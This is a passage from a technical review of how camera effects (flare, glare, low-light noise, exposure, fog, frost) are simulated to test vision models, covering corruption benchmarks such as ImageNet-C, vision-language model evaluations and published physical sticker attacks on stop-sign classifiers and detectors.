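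*How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2020) simulates the two main causes of flare shapes separately. Dust and scratches scatter light into halos and streaks around the light source. Reflections between lens surfaces form ghosts, which are bright discs or arcs, usually on the line through the source and the centre of the picture. Each surface between air and glass reflects about 4 percent of the light, or under 1 percent with a good coating. Light has to reflect twice to head towards the sensor again, so in a well-coated lens a ghost contains less than a ten-thousandth of the source's light. Even this can be visible, because the sun is hundreds of thousands of times brighter than a sunlit road. A lens with five glass elements has ten surfaces, which make 45 pairs that can each produce a ghost.

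Wu and colleagues simulated halos and streaks by drawing random dots and lines on a virtual aperture and calculating how light waves passing through it would spread. Ghosts depend on the exact design of the lens, which manufacturers rarely publish, so the researchers photographed them instead. They rotated a phone camera in front of a lamp in a dark room and took a picture every 0.15 degrees. Cameras of the same design produce similar ghosts, but ghosts from a phone may look quite different from those from a car's camera. *Flare7K* (2022), a set of night-time flare images, imitates the appearance of real flare instead of simulating its physics, because the dirt on lenses varies too much to model.

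Software then adds the flare image to the photograph. It should do this in a linear image, whose values are proportional to light, before any clipping. The table shows why, using a sign with dark parts at 0.05 and bright parts at 0.20 of the sensor's maximum. Contrast is the difference between the two values divided by their sum.

| Condition | Dark part | Bright part | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
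| No glare | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Veil of 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Veil of 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 (clipped from 1.10) | 0.03 |
| Veil of 0.90, exposure halved | 0.475 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

A veil of 0.50 reduces the contrast to a fifth, but the two parts still differ by 0.15, the same as without glare. Later processing can stretch that difference and make the sign readable again, although the extra light adds noise. At 0.90, clipping removes two-thirds of the difference, and no later step can restore it. A digital test that blends a white layer over the finished picture shrinks the difference without clipping it, so the test can't show when a sign becomes unrecoverable.

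Wu and colleagues make an ordinary photograph approximately linear by reversing its tone curve with a power chosen at random between 1.8 and 2.2. In *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General-Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources Recovery*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2023) object that real tone curves also flatten out near white, which a simple power doesn't reverse. Most of the scene lies on the straighter part of the curve and comes out about right, but the area around a lamp lies on the flat part, where large differences in light produce only small differences in pixel values. Flare taken from ordinary photographs is therefore too uniform near its source.

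Choosing the strength of the flare is harder. In *FlareX*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for placing flare at random and often making it far too bright. Their software estimates the distance to each light source, then dims the flare according to the square of that distance and the angle at which the light arrives. It also renders 3,000 pairs of pictures from 60 three-dimensional scenes. When tested on real photographs, four flare-removal networks made typical pixel errors roughly 2 to 15 percent smaller after training on the FlareX dataset than after training on the best of four earlier ones. FlareX also contains more kinds of flare, so the better placement may explain only part of the improvement. The distance rule suits lamps but not the sun, whose brightness doesn't depend on the distance the software estimates.

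A developer can measure a camera's veiling glare instead of guessing it. Under the standard ISO 9358, a tester photographs a black target surrounded by a large, bright, even light. The veiling glare index is the brightness recorded at the target divided by that of the surround. In simulations by Talvala and colleagues, a good single-lens reflex camera can record a brightness range of about 500 to 1 when a bright area fills half the view, and a compact camera only about 130 to 1. A veil that is realistic for one camera can therefore be several times too strong or too weak for another.

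### Low light

A sensor turns photons into electrons and measures how many each pixel has collected. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N between exposures. This is shot noise. The electronics add read noise, which typically amounts to a few electrons however much light there is. If the read noise is r electrons, the ratio of signal to noise is

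N / √(N + r²)

With a read noise of 3 electrons, a pixel that collects 1,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 10 electrons and the ratio falls to about 2.3.

Dividing a daylight picture by 100 does not have this effect, because it reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor and leaves their ratio at 31, apart from rounding. Rounding does lose information in an 8-bit file, but this differs from the loss that darkness causes. With a tone curve of power 1/2.2, a hundredfold drop in light divides finished values by about 8, which leaves roughly 32 of the 256 brightness levels. A model given such a picture receives a dark, clean image with too few shades, whereas a real camera in low light produces a noisy one.

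Noise obscures small details more than large shapes. Suppose the bright and dark parts of a sign yield 10 and 2.5 electrons per pixel. The difference of 7.5 is only about 1.4 times the combined noise of the two pixels, but averaging over 25 pixels in each part raises this ratio to about 7. The outline of a large sign can therefore remain visible when its lettering does not. A digitally darkened picture keeps both, so it gives a false idea of which signs a model will misread.

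A more faithful method starts from a linear image. It scales each value down to the expected number of electrons, draws a random count for each pixel, adds read noise, and multiplies the result by the camera's gain (its electronic amplification). Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, follow these steps to simulate 100 to 300 times less light. The noise already in the clean picture hardly matters. In the example above, scaling shrinks it from 32 electrons to 0.3, while the new noise is about 4.4.

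Wei and colleagues also found that the simple formula leaves out effects that matter in near darkness. Read noise produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does. Each row of pixels shares a small random offset, which appears as horizontal bands. Conversion to digital values adds rounding error. The researchers measured these effects by photographing an evenly lit surface and taking pictures with the lens cap on. They then trained networks to remove noise and tested them on real dark pictures. Compared with training on shot noise and bell-curve read noise alone, training on the full noise model reduced the typical error by about 10 percent at 100-fold amplification and nearly 30 percent at 300-fold. At 300-fold, the network also did as well as one trained on real pairs of dark and bright pictures. The simple formula is therefore a fair approximation of dusk, but not of an unlit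 road at night. The test measured picture quality, and a detector might be less sensitive to the difference.

Low-light images can also have colour casts. A camera subtracts a fixed value, the black level, from every pixel because its sensor gives a small reading even in total darkness, but the correct value drifts with temperature and exposure time. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari et al., 2026) traces the purplish shadows in brightened night pictures mainly to errors in this value. On a 12-bit sensor, which has 4,096 levels, an error of 2 levels is invisible by day, but 200-fold amplification turns it into 400 levels, about a tenth of the full range. A simulation whose noise averages zero does not produce these casts.

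Current practice is simpler than these models. To produce low-light pictures, Ashrafee and Krawczyk raise each pixel value x of an ordinary photograph to a power γ greater than 1, then add shot noise and read noise:

y = Poisson(k·x^γ)/k + n

Here k is the number of photons that a white pixel receives and n is the read noise. The noise terms are sensible, but raising pixel values to the power γ is a doubtful way to imitate less light. With γ = 2, finished pixel values of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, so their ratio rises from 4 to 16. Real dimming multiplies all the light by one factor, so the ratio would still be 4 after a simple power tone curve. With γ = 2.2, the operation undoes a common tone curve, and the picture looks dark because that curve is missing.

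Ashrafee and Krawczyk's system has to recognise the type of degradation before it repairs a picture, and it recognised only 7 of 15 real low-light photographs. The researchers blame the features the system uses for recognition. Another possible explanation is that the synthetic darkness doesn't look much like real darkness, but the sample is tiny.

### What a camera does in the dark

Cameras rarely produce dark pictures at night because they adjust their settings to keep the brightness up. They first lengthen the exposure. Going from 1/1,000 to 1/30 of a second raises the signal from 10 electrons to about 330 and the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.3 to 18.

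Longer exposures cause motion blur. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 cm during a 1/30-second exposure. With the 6 mm lens and 3-micrometre pixels from the dust example, a sign 3 metres to the side of the camera's path smears across about 7 pixels when it is 20 metres ahead and 29 pixels when it is 10 metres ahead. Objects straight ahead hardly blur. Applying a single blur to the whole picture is therefore wrong for a moving car, although it suits a shaking camera.

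When the camera can't lengthen the exposure any further, it increases the gain. This brightens signal and noise together, so it improves the signal-to-noise ratio little, if at all. Noise reduction then averages similar neighbouring pixels, which removes grain from the image the model receives, but also faint lettering and texture. Some cameras instead combine a burst of short exposures, which reduces noise with less blur, but Wei and colleagues warn that moving vehicles and people can leave ghostly double images.

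Even a perfect model of the sensor cannot turn a daytime photograph into a night-time one, because the light comes from different places. During the day, the sky is usually the brightest part of the picture and the sun determines where shadows fall. At night, the sky is black, headlights illuminate the nearby road, and retroreflective signs may be bright enough to saturate the sensor while a pedestrian beside them is almost invisible.

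### Overexposure and exposure control

Saturation occurs when a pixel receives more light than it can record. Multiplying the values in a finished picture imitates this poorly because it clips pixels at too low an exposure. If two parts of a sign receive 0.3 and 0.6 of the maximum light, doubling the exposure raises them to 0.6 and 1.2, and the camera clips the second to 1. After the 1/2.2 tone curve they appear as 0.79 and 1.00, so the sign is still legible. In the original finished picture, the same parts have values of 0.58 and 0.79. Doubling those gives 1.16 and 1.59, which both clip to 1, so the two parts become indistinguishable.

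Saturation also changes colours, because each colour channel clips separately. At four times the exposure, a red sign with linear values of 0.6 in red and 0.1 in green and blue becomes 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. The sign turns pink because the red channel is only 2.5 times as strong as the others, down from 6 times. A colour-preserving brightness control would keep the sign red.

Editing a photograph cannot reliably simulate a shorter exposure. Darkening the image by half turns an overexposed white sky or illuminated sign flat grey, whereas a camera set to half the exposure might have recorded the clouds or the sign's lettering.

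Both kinds of test should account for automatic exposure. Zhou and colleagues took 100 pictures with a phone, with and without strong lights in view. The average exposure was about 1/1,000 of a second without a strong light and 1/13,000 with one, so the rest of the scene received about a thirteenth of the exposure. The real camera therefore darkens everything except the glare, whereas a digital test that only adds glare brightens the whole picture. To imitate the camera, Zhou and colleagues give the scene less weight wherever the flare is bright. This reproduces the overall balance better, but a real camera shortens the exposure for every pixel, including those far from the light.

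In the last row of the glare table, halving the exposure brings the bright part of the sign below the clipping point, and the contrast recovers from 0.03 to 0.07. The veil prevents further recovery, because a shorter exposure dims the sign and the veil equally. The sensor also collects fewer electrons, so the image is noisier. Automatic exposure takes time to react. When a car leaves a tunnel, the first few frames may be almost white, and a test on single pictures with ideal exposure would not include them.

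High-dynamic-range sensors, which are common in cars, combine long and short exposures or use pixels of different sensitivity. Some can record a brightness range of a million to one in a single picture, so a sign and the low sun behind it can both stay below the clipping point. A digital test that clips the picture as an ordinary camera would is therefore too harsh for these sensors. But these sensors have their own faults. If the exposures are taken one after another, a moving car is in a different place in each and can have a double edge. Many LED traffic lights also flicker too fast for people to notice, and a very short exposure can capture one while it is off.

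A wider dynamic range does not remove glare, because the stray light reaches the sensor along with the light from the sign. Talvala and colleagues give the example of a pixel where the glare is 15 times as strong as the scene. If the sensor records 8 bits, only about 4 of them describe the scene, so that part of the picture has only about 16 brightness levels.

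## Software-only tests: what the benchmark operations do

Most published tests of bad weather and dirty lenses use cruder operations than the optical models above. The first of these tests came from software engineers who wanted many test pictures to find bugs in neural networks.

### Early testing tools

*DeepXplore* (2017) gives one picture to several networks trained for the same task, then changes the picture step by step until one network's output differs from the rest. Nobody has to label the new picture, because differing outputs mean that at least one network is wrong. Three rules limit the changes, each simulating a real condition. The lighting rule makes every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount. The rule for a partly blocked camera keeps the changes inside one small rectangle. The rule for dirt on the lens darkens many tiny squares, which have hard edges, unlike the faint,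 wide marks that real specks leave.

Using only the lighting rule and 2,000 road pictures, *DeepXplore* found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of three steering networks. The tool calculates which direction of change is more likely to cause a disagreement and keeps going until it finds one. The count therefore shows how easy failures are to find and doesn't measure how often a change of light would cause them.

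Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied nine operations to pictures from a self-driving competition. They brightened a picture by adding between 10 and 100 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and made fog and rain with Photoshop filters. Their test relies on the idea that a car should steer the same way on the same road in any weather. A network fails on an edited picture if

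(θ_human − θ_edited)² > λ·E

where θ_human is the human driver's steering angle, θ_edited is the network's angle for the edited picture, and E is the network's average squared error on the unedited pictures. The tester chooses the tolerance λ, so the number of failures depends partly on that choice. The tool found thousands of failures in three networks. On the pictures that broke the rule, the average squared error was 0.41, compared with 0.035 on the originals. But the rule picks out pictures with large errors, so the gap doesn't reveal how much fog or brightness changes steering in general.

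*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) introduced VeriVis, which tests every possible setting of an operation instead of searching for settings that cause errors. In one example, a single operation changed a classifier's label from "pomegranate" to "starfish". Exhaustive testing can show how a network responds to an operation, but not whether the resulting images look like ones a camera would record. *DeepRoad* (2018) criticized *DeepTest*, which simulates rain by drawing lines over the picture, for producing unrealistic images. *DeepRoad* used a network to generate rainy and snowy scenes instead.

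### How ImageNet-C makes fog

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) turned such operations into a standard test for classifiers. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday pictures. Four more, including spatter, are optional.

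The code is public, but the details below come from a copy adapted for YAMLE, a machine-learning package. The changes listed for that copy mainly concern image size and motion blur, and they do not alter the formulas for fog, frost, brightness and spatter.

The fog begins as a random cloud pattern, which the code draws with a method called the diamond-square algorithm. It starts from a coarse grid of points and gives the centre of each square the average of its corners plus a random offset. It fills in the midpoints between neighbouring points in the same way, halves the spacing, and repeats with smaller offsets until every pixel has a value. The code then rescales the pattern to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and mixes it with the photograph:

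F = (I + c·P) · M/(M + c)

Here I is the photograph, P is the cloud pattern, c is the strength of the fog and M is the brightest value in the photograph. Most photographs contain something close to white, so M is about 1 and the formula becomes

F = t·I + (1 − t)·P, with t = 1/(1 + c)

ImageNet-C fog is a flat overlay with a cloudy texture. Its formula resembles Koschmieder's, but t is the same for every pixel, whatever its distance. The code takes no distance map, and neither does the version in Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.perturbation*, part of a library for detecting unusual data.

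The cloud pattern also replaces the airlight, which makes some of the fog black. At level 1, c is 1.5 and t is 0.40. If a sign has parts of brightness 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.92 and 0.68 under a white part of the cloud, and 0.32 and 0.08 under a black part. Real daytime fog would shift all of them towards the same pale grey.

Fog levels 3 and 4 have the same strength and differ only in texture. A second parameter in the code, w, controls the texture. The random offsets shrink by a factor of w² each time the grid spacing halves. w² is 4 at level 1 and about 2 at level 5, so the higher levels have much more fine detail. Real fog is smooth at the scale of a few pixels, so a classifier that fails at level 5 might be reacting to the grain of the pattern instead of the loss of contrast.

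### Frost, brightness and spatter

The table gives the settings for full-sized images. The spatter percentages are estimates, calculated from the code's parameters, of how much of the picture the water can cover.

| Level | Fog (c, w) | Scene's contrast left in fog | Frost (weight of scene, weight of frost) | Added brightness | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 2 | 40% | 1.00, 0.40 | 0.1 | Water, 3% |
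| 2 | 2, 2 | 33% | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.2 | Water, 14% |
| 3 | 2.5, 1.7 | 29% | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.3 | Water, 24% |
| 4 | 2.5, 1.5 | 29% | 0.65, 0.70 | 0.4 | Mud |
| 5 | 3, 1.4 | 25% | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.5 | Mud |

To make frost, the code picks one of five frost photographs at random (a sixth is listed but never chosen), crops it, and adds it to the scene with the weights in the table. The operation is a special case of the dirt formula, a·I + b, with the same a everywhere. Thick ice and bare glass therefore let through the same share of the scene's light, and at level 1 the ice blocks none of it. The two weights total at least 1.35, so bright parts of the scene often exceed the maximum and clip to white. The code doesn't blur the frost, although ice on a lens would be far out of focus.

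For brightness, the code converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, which is the highest of its red, green and blue levels. It adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value and clips the result at 1, so the picture gets lighter at every severity level. Hendrycks and Dietterich present this corruption as variation in daylight, but a good score on it is no evidence that a model can cope with dusk. It is also a poor model of overexposure, because it preserves colours that a saturated sensor would change. Some newer tools, such as AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox*, have separate operations for brightening and darkening.

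The spatter code blurs random noise and keeps only the parts above a threshold, which leaves irregular blobs. At levels 1 to 3, it shades the blobs to look raised and adds them to the picture in pale turquoise, as water. Unlike real drops, they don't bend the light. At levels 4 and 5, the blobs are brown mud and replace the scene behind them. A fall in a model's score between levels 3 and 4 therefore reflects the change from water to mud as well as the change in amount.

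### Scoring against an old network

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each corruption, they add up the model's error rates over the five levels and divide by AlexNet's total. ResNet-50, a later and much better network, scores 66 percent for fog, 57 for brightness and 75 for frost. In the digital fog, then, it makes 66 errors for every 100 that AlexNet makes. This relative score doesn't show how often ResNet-50 fails in digital fog or in real fog.

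Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's error rate averages 76.7 percent of AlexNet's. On clean pictures it is only 55 percent of AlexNet's (23.9 against 43.5 percent), so ResNet-50's advantage shrinks on corrupted pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which subtracts each model's clean errors first. By that measure, robustness hardly changed between the two networks, so ResNet-50 does better in digital fog mainly because it is a better classifier to begin with.

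A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests stability with short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by getting brighter. The score depends on how often the model's label changes between neighbouring frames. These sequences are closer to what a car's camera records than a single edited photograph is, but a model can get a perfect score by giving the same wrong label to every frame.

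### Traffic signs, depth and real lenses

Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) made *CURE-TSR*, a set of more than two million real and simulated images of traffic signs. Its operations include dirty lenses, haze, darkening and overexposure. Its companion, CURE-TSD, applies similar operations to video, in which a system has to find the signs as well as identify them. When the team tested two detection systems on the real-world part of CURE-TSD, severe conditions reduced precision (the share of detections that were correct) by 29 percent on average and recall (the share of signs found) by 68 percent.

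*3D Common Corruptions* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) supplies the missing distances with a measured or estimated depth map, so fog thickens with distance and objects at different depths blur by different amounts. Even a rough depth map should produce more realistic fog than no map at all.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2020) used most of the ImageNet-C operations and added others they considered more realistic. They tested segmentation models on almost 400,000 images covering 19 types of corruption. For lens blur, they used optical design software to calculate how three lenses would spread light from a point. The blur grows towards the edges of the picture, as it does with a real lens.

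The table gives mIoU in percent on street scenes for three of their models, averaged over the severity levels.

| Model | Clean | Realistic lens blur | Brightness | Spatter | Fog | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ (Xception-71) | 78.6 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 50.4 | 64.1 | 20.2 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 76.9 | 60.4 | 42.7 | 34.4 | 16.2 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 80.3 | 75.9 | 47.3 | 67.9 | 32.6 |

DeepLabv3+ and PSPNet score almost the same on clean pictures, but PSPNet scores 30 points lower in digital fog. This fog doesn't thicken with distance as real fog does, so we can't tell from the table whether the gap would be as large on a real foggy road.

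The realistic lens blur lowered most models' mIoU by only about 2 points, while ImageNet-C's defocus blur lowered the same DeepLabv3+ model's by 18. The calculated lenses may have been much sharper than the simulated defocus, so the smaller drop doesn't show that models handle real blur well. Kamann and Rother found that the lens blur mainly affected distant objects, and that models overlooked people or confused them with riders. Missing a distant pedestrian barely changes mIoU because the pedestrian covers so few pixels.

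Kamann and Rother's noise operation raises the same problem of unequal severity. ImageNet-C adds shot noise to finished pixel values, which makes the noise three times as strong at a value of 0.9 as at 0.1. In a real finished picture, the dark areas are usually noisier, because the tone curve brightens them and their noise together. Kamann and Rother add noise to linear values and make it strongest in dark areas. DeepLabv3+ scored 50.2 on this noise and 19.4 on ImageNet-C's shot noise, both averaged over the first three levels. Models may tolerate realistic noise better, or the realistic noise may just have been weaker, since nobody matched the amounts.

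### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in text. They pose a new difficulty for testing because they can give plausible answers even when they get little information from the picture.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, which tests 12 vision-language models on questions about driving scenes. The models received clean pictures, corrupted pictures or no picture. They often gave plausible answers even when the picture was badly degraded or missing, apparently by relying on general knowledge and on clues in the question. For example, a model can guess that a car ahead is "moving forward" because that is usually true. If a model's score barely falls in digital fog, the model may be robust, or it may not have been using the picture. Testing the model without the picture can separate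 these explanations and takes very little extra work.

In *A Dual-Judge Evaluation Protocol for Vision-Language Models in Legally Grounded Tasks*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) covered 30 UK traffic signs until 80, 70, 50, 30, 20 or 10 percent of each remained visible. One method placed an opaque rectangle at a random position, to imitate a tree or a passing vehicle. The other raised a rectangle from the bottom of the sign, as if a vehicle stood in front of it. With the uncovered originals, this made 390 pictures. Four systems described each picture three times, which gave 4,680 answers.

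A language model then marked each answer out of 10. A second, stricter check tested only whether the answer meant the same as a reference description written by people. The table combines results for all four systems and both ways of covering the sign. Its middle column is the study's counts divided by the number of answers at each level.

| Share of sign in view | Answers that scored above 7 | Share of those that failed the strict check |
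|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 22% |
| 80% | 44% | 32% |
| 70% | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 27% |
| 30% | 8% | 63% |
| 20% | 9% | 55% |
| 10% | 5% | 54% |

Good answers became rare once less than half of the sign was in view. When a sign was mostly hidden, more than half of the high-scoring answers failed the strict check (last column). The check is harsh, since it also rejected 22 percent of the high-scoring answers about fully visible signs, and some of those failures may be due to wording. Even so, the increase suggests that fluent guesses can earn high marks. A developer who used only the mark out of 10 would overestimate how well the systems read hidden signs.

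Scores fell more steeply between 100 and 50 percent when the rectangle was placed at random than when it rose from the bottom, because many signs have their symbols and text near the top. All four systems used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the scores themselves are weak evidence of how newer models would perform. The rectangles are also simpler than real obstructions. Branches leave small gaps, and a passing lorry hides a sign only briefly, so a system that processes video could use the frames before and after.

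### What changing one thing at a time can reveal

The main strength of these tests is that only the corruption changes, so any change in the output must come from it. Real photographs of foggy roads can't isolate the effect of fog this way, because they also tend to differ from photographs of clear roads in light, traffic and location.

Digital tests are particularly good at catching regressions, where a new version of a model is worse than the old one in some respect, because their conditions are controlled. Kamann and Rother replaced one module of the DeepLabv3+ model in the table with one found by automated search. The clean score rose from 78.6 to 78.8 and the fog score barely changed, from 64.1 to 64.0, but the score under Gaussian noise halved from 14.9 to 7.3. A team that tested only on clean pictures would have adopted the new module as a small improvement. Even if the noise is unrealistic,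 the result is useful because it shows that the new module made the model more fragile and gives the team a reason to investigate.

For comparisons like this, both versions must be tested on identical corrupted pictures. The code draws a new cloud each time it runs, so a team should save the pictures and reuse them. Training on the corruptions can also make the comparison misleading. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because a model trained on thousands of diamond-square clouds may learn to ignore that pattern without getting better at handling fog.

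Software-only tests can't measure a failure rate on the road, partly because that rate depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector misses 2 percent of signs in clear air and 30 percent in fog, and 1 percent of driving takes place in fog. It misses 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 30, or about 2.3 percent of signs overall. An average that counts clear air and fog equally gives 16 percent. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of robustness weights each corruption by its real-world frequency, but their benchmark score weights all 15 equally. Equal weighting is reasonable for a general benchmark, since the frequencies differ between places such as Norway and Arizona, but the resulting score doesn't estimate the risk in any particular place.

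Real conditions also occur together. A wet night brings darkness, drops on the windscreen and glare from headlamps, while ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time. Tian and colleagues did combine operations, but they chose the combinations that activated the most new units in the network. This is a sensible way to explore a network's behaviour, but it doesn't account for which conditions occur together on a road.

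### Severity levels have no units

Even perfect weather statistics wouldn't turn these scores into a failure rate, because nobody knows what weather a given severity level represents. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a packaged version of the code, defines severity only as a whole-number strength from 0 to 5. Benchmark designers often choose levels strong enough to cause errors but weak enough for a person to recognise the object, and a weather station can't measure either of those things.

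The visibility implied by a level of ImageNet-C fog depends on how far away the object is. If pixel values are proportional to light, a transmission t at distance d corresponds to a visibility of 3.0·d/ln(1/t). At level 1, where t is 0.40, a sign 20 metres away looks as faded as it would with a visibility of 65 metres, while a building 100 metres away in the same picture looks as it would with a visibility of 327 metres. At level 5, the figures are 43 and 216 metres. The sign at the mildest level therefore appears to be in denser fog than the building at the most severe level. Because no single visibility describes either picture, a requirement such as "must detect stop signs at level 3" can't be translated into one about driving in fog with 100-metre visibility.

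The severity levels of different corruptions aren't comparable. DeepLabv3+ scored 64 in fog and 20 in frost, but it isn't necessarily worse at coping with frost, because the designers could have reversed the order by choosing thicker fog and thinner ice.

Some operations have a natural unit. For shot noise, the severity parameter is the number of photons a white pixel receives, which falls from 60 at level 1 to 3 at level 5. An engineer could compare these numbers with a real sensor, although the count is wrong for darker pixels because the code applies it after the tone curve. The UK sign study measures severity as the share of the sign in view, which anyone can check on a real sign with a tape measure. Fog can also have a unit if the software uses a distance map and the tester reports the scattering coefficient β.

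## Experiments with stickers on real signs

A sticker that fools a model in an edited picture may not fool it on a real sign. Most physical tests use optimised stickers. Some have a computed pattern and others are ordinary stickers placed in a computed position, a difference that matters a great deal outdoors.

### A stop sign read as a speed limit

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment, in which black and white stickers made a classifier read a US stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. A pattern computed for a single picture may stop working when the camera moves, so the researchers computed theirs over many pictures. Some were real photographs of signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The researchers also used software to crop the sign at random, change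 the brightness and distort the shape. They included photographs because they expected software alone to miss subtle physical effects.

The experiments tested two small classifiers. The first, trained on 17 types of US sign, was right on 91 percent of its test pictures. The second, trained on German signs with US stop signs swapped in, was right on 95.7 percent.

For the stationary tests, the team photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A picture counted as a success only if the classifier gave the intended wrong label and had correctly labelled an unaltered sign from the same position. The stickers succeeded from all 15 positions against the US classifier and from 12 against the German one. A different set, arranged to look like graffiti, succeeded from 10 positions against the US classifier.

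The researchers then mounted a phone on a car and drove towards the sign from about 76 metres away, at up to 32 km/h. They classified every tenth frame of the video. The stickers produced the intended wrong label in 84.8 percent of these frames with the US classifier and 87.5 percent with the German one. The US classifier labelled an unaltered sign correctly in every sampled frame.

These are high rates, but the researchers cut the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. The classifiers also took images of only 32 × 32 pixels, so each pixel covered about 2.4 cm of a 76 cm sign. Even from 12 metres, a stop sign in a phone photograph is well over 32 pixels wide, so shrinking the pictures left near and far signs almost equally detailed. The stationary tests are therefore weak evidence of whether a pattern still works at a distance. The graffiti results fit this explanation, because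 all five failures happened at about 3 metres or less.

### From classifiers to detectors

A car has to find each sign in an uncropped camera image before it can classify it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) raised this objection within months, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the stop sign experiment, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They gave no counts because they considered the result too clear to need a significance test.

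Lu and colleagues offered several explanations. A detector's boxes fit objects loosely, so the pattern's position in the box changes from one frame to the next. A detector also processes the sign's surroundings, and YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64 × 64 pixels, so a pattern has to counteract more of the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues tested the effect of cropping with roughly random crops that contained most of the sign. The US classifier then gave the intended label in 70 percent of cases, down from 100, and the German one in 60 percent, down from 80. But they still misread the sign in 90 and 100 percent of cases, respectively, so loose cropping mostly changed which wrong label they gave.

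A simpler explanation for the detectors' success is that the stickers were not designed to fool them. A pattern made for one network often works less well on another. The objection therefore showed that these particular stickers did not fool two detectors, but not that detectors were safe in general. Lu and colleagues were careful to claim only that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical pattern that fooled a detector.

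*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017) presented patterns that worked on detectors, but also confirmed that Faster R-CNN reliably found the earlier stickered signs. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then computed patterns against the detector YOLO v2. Their first attempts failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the picture, which supports the argument that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. The patterns worked much better once they allowed for changes in position and rotation. The table shows how often each detector missed the sign in videos that began 9 metres away.

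| Detector | Alteration | Frames missed indoors | Frames missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster over the whole sign | 86% | 73% |
| YOLO v2 | Two stickers | 85% | 63% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster over the whole sign | 86% | 40% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two stickers | 59% | 19% |

The patterns worked less well outdoors, especially against Faster R-CNN, which the researchers hadn't used when computing them. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a real system would probably act on what it detects in the majority of frames. By that rule, the two stickers would hide the sign from YOLO v2 outdoors but not from Faster R-CNN.

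The percentages are less precise than they look. Each is based on 209 to 249 video frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a few seconds of film is closer to one trial than to 200. Some of the missed frames may also have had nothing to do with the pattern, and the study gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way.

Distance is a bigger limitation, because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 9 metres in about two-thirds of a second and would need to start braking well before the point where these videos begin. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the patterns failed at long distances, at sharp angles and in poor light, when the camera still recorded the sign's shape, colour and lettering but lost the details of the pattern. The experiment therefore shows that a physical pattern can fool a detector at close range, but not that it would make a car drive through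 a junction. The researchers tested the detector alone, and tests on complete commercial cars come later.

### How rendering changes the measured danger

Filming real signs is slow, so each of these experiments used only a few. REAP, the benchmark by Hingun and colleagues described earlier, pastes stickers onto thousands of photographed signs with realistic perspective and lighting. To find out how much this realism matters, the researchers compared REAP with a simpler digital test of a kind common in earlier work. The simpler test takes a computer-drawn sign, rotates it by up to 15 degrees and pastes it at a random place in a street photograph, without matching the photograph's lighting.

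The table gives the success rate of the stickers, in percent, for three detectors. A sticker succeeds if the detector finds the sign without it but misses or mislabels the sign with it. The small sticker measures 25 × 25 cm and would cover about 9 percent of a stop sign 91 cm wide. The large version consists of two stickers of 25 × 51 cm, which together would cover about 37 percent.

| Detector | Small, simple test | Small, REAP | Large, simple test | Large, REAP |
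|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |

The simple test made small stickers appear roughly twice as dangerous. The gap was much smaller for large stickers, probably because stickers that cover over a third of a sign hide a lot of it however the software draws them. Hingun and colleagues note that the earlier physical experiments on stop signs used stickers close in size to the large ones in their own tests, which helps explain the high success rates in those experiments.

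The types of sign that were most vulnerable in the simple test were not consistently the most vulnerable in REAP, so scaling all the simple test's scores by a fixed factor wouldn't correct them. Lighting explains part of the difference in success rates between the two tests, since leaving out REAP's relighting step raised the rate by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 points for YOLOF. The drawn signs are one of several possible causes of the remaining difference, because the simple test used them both to compute the stickers and to display them.

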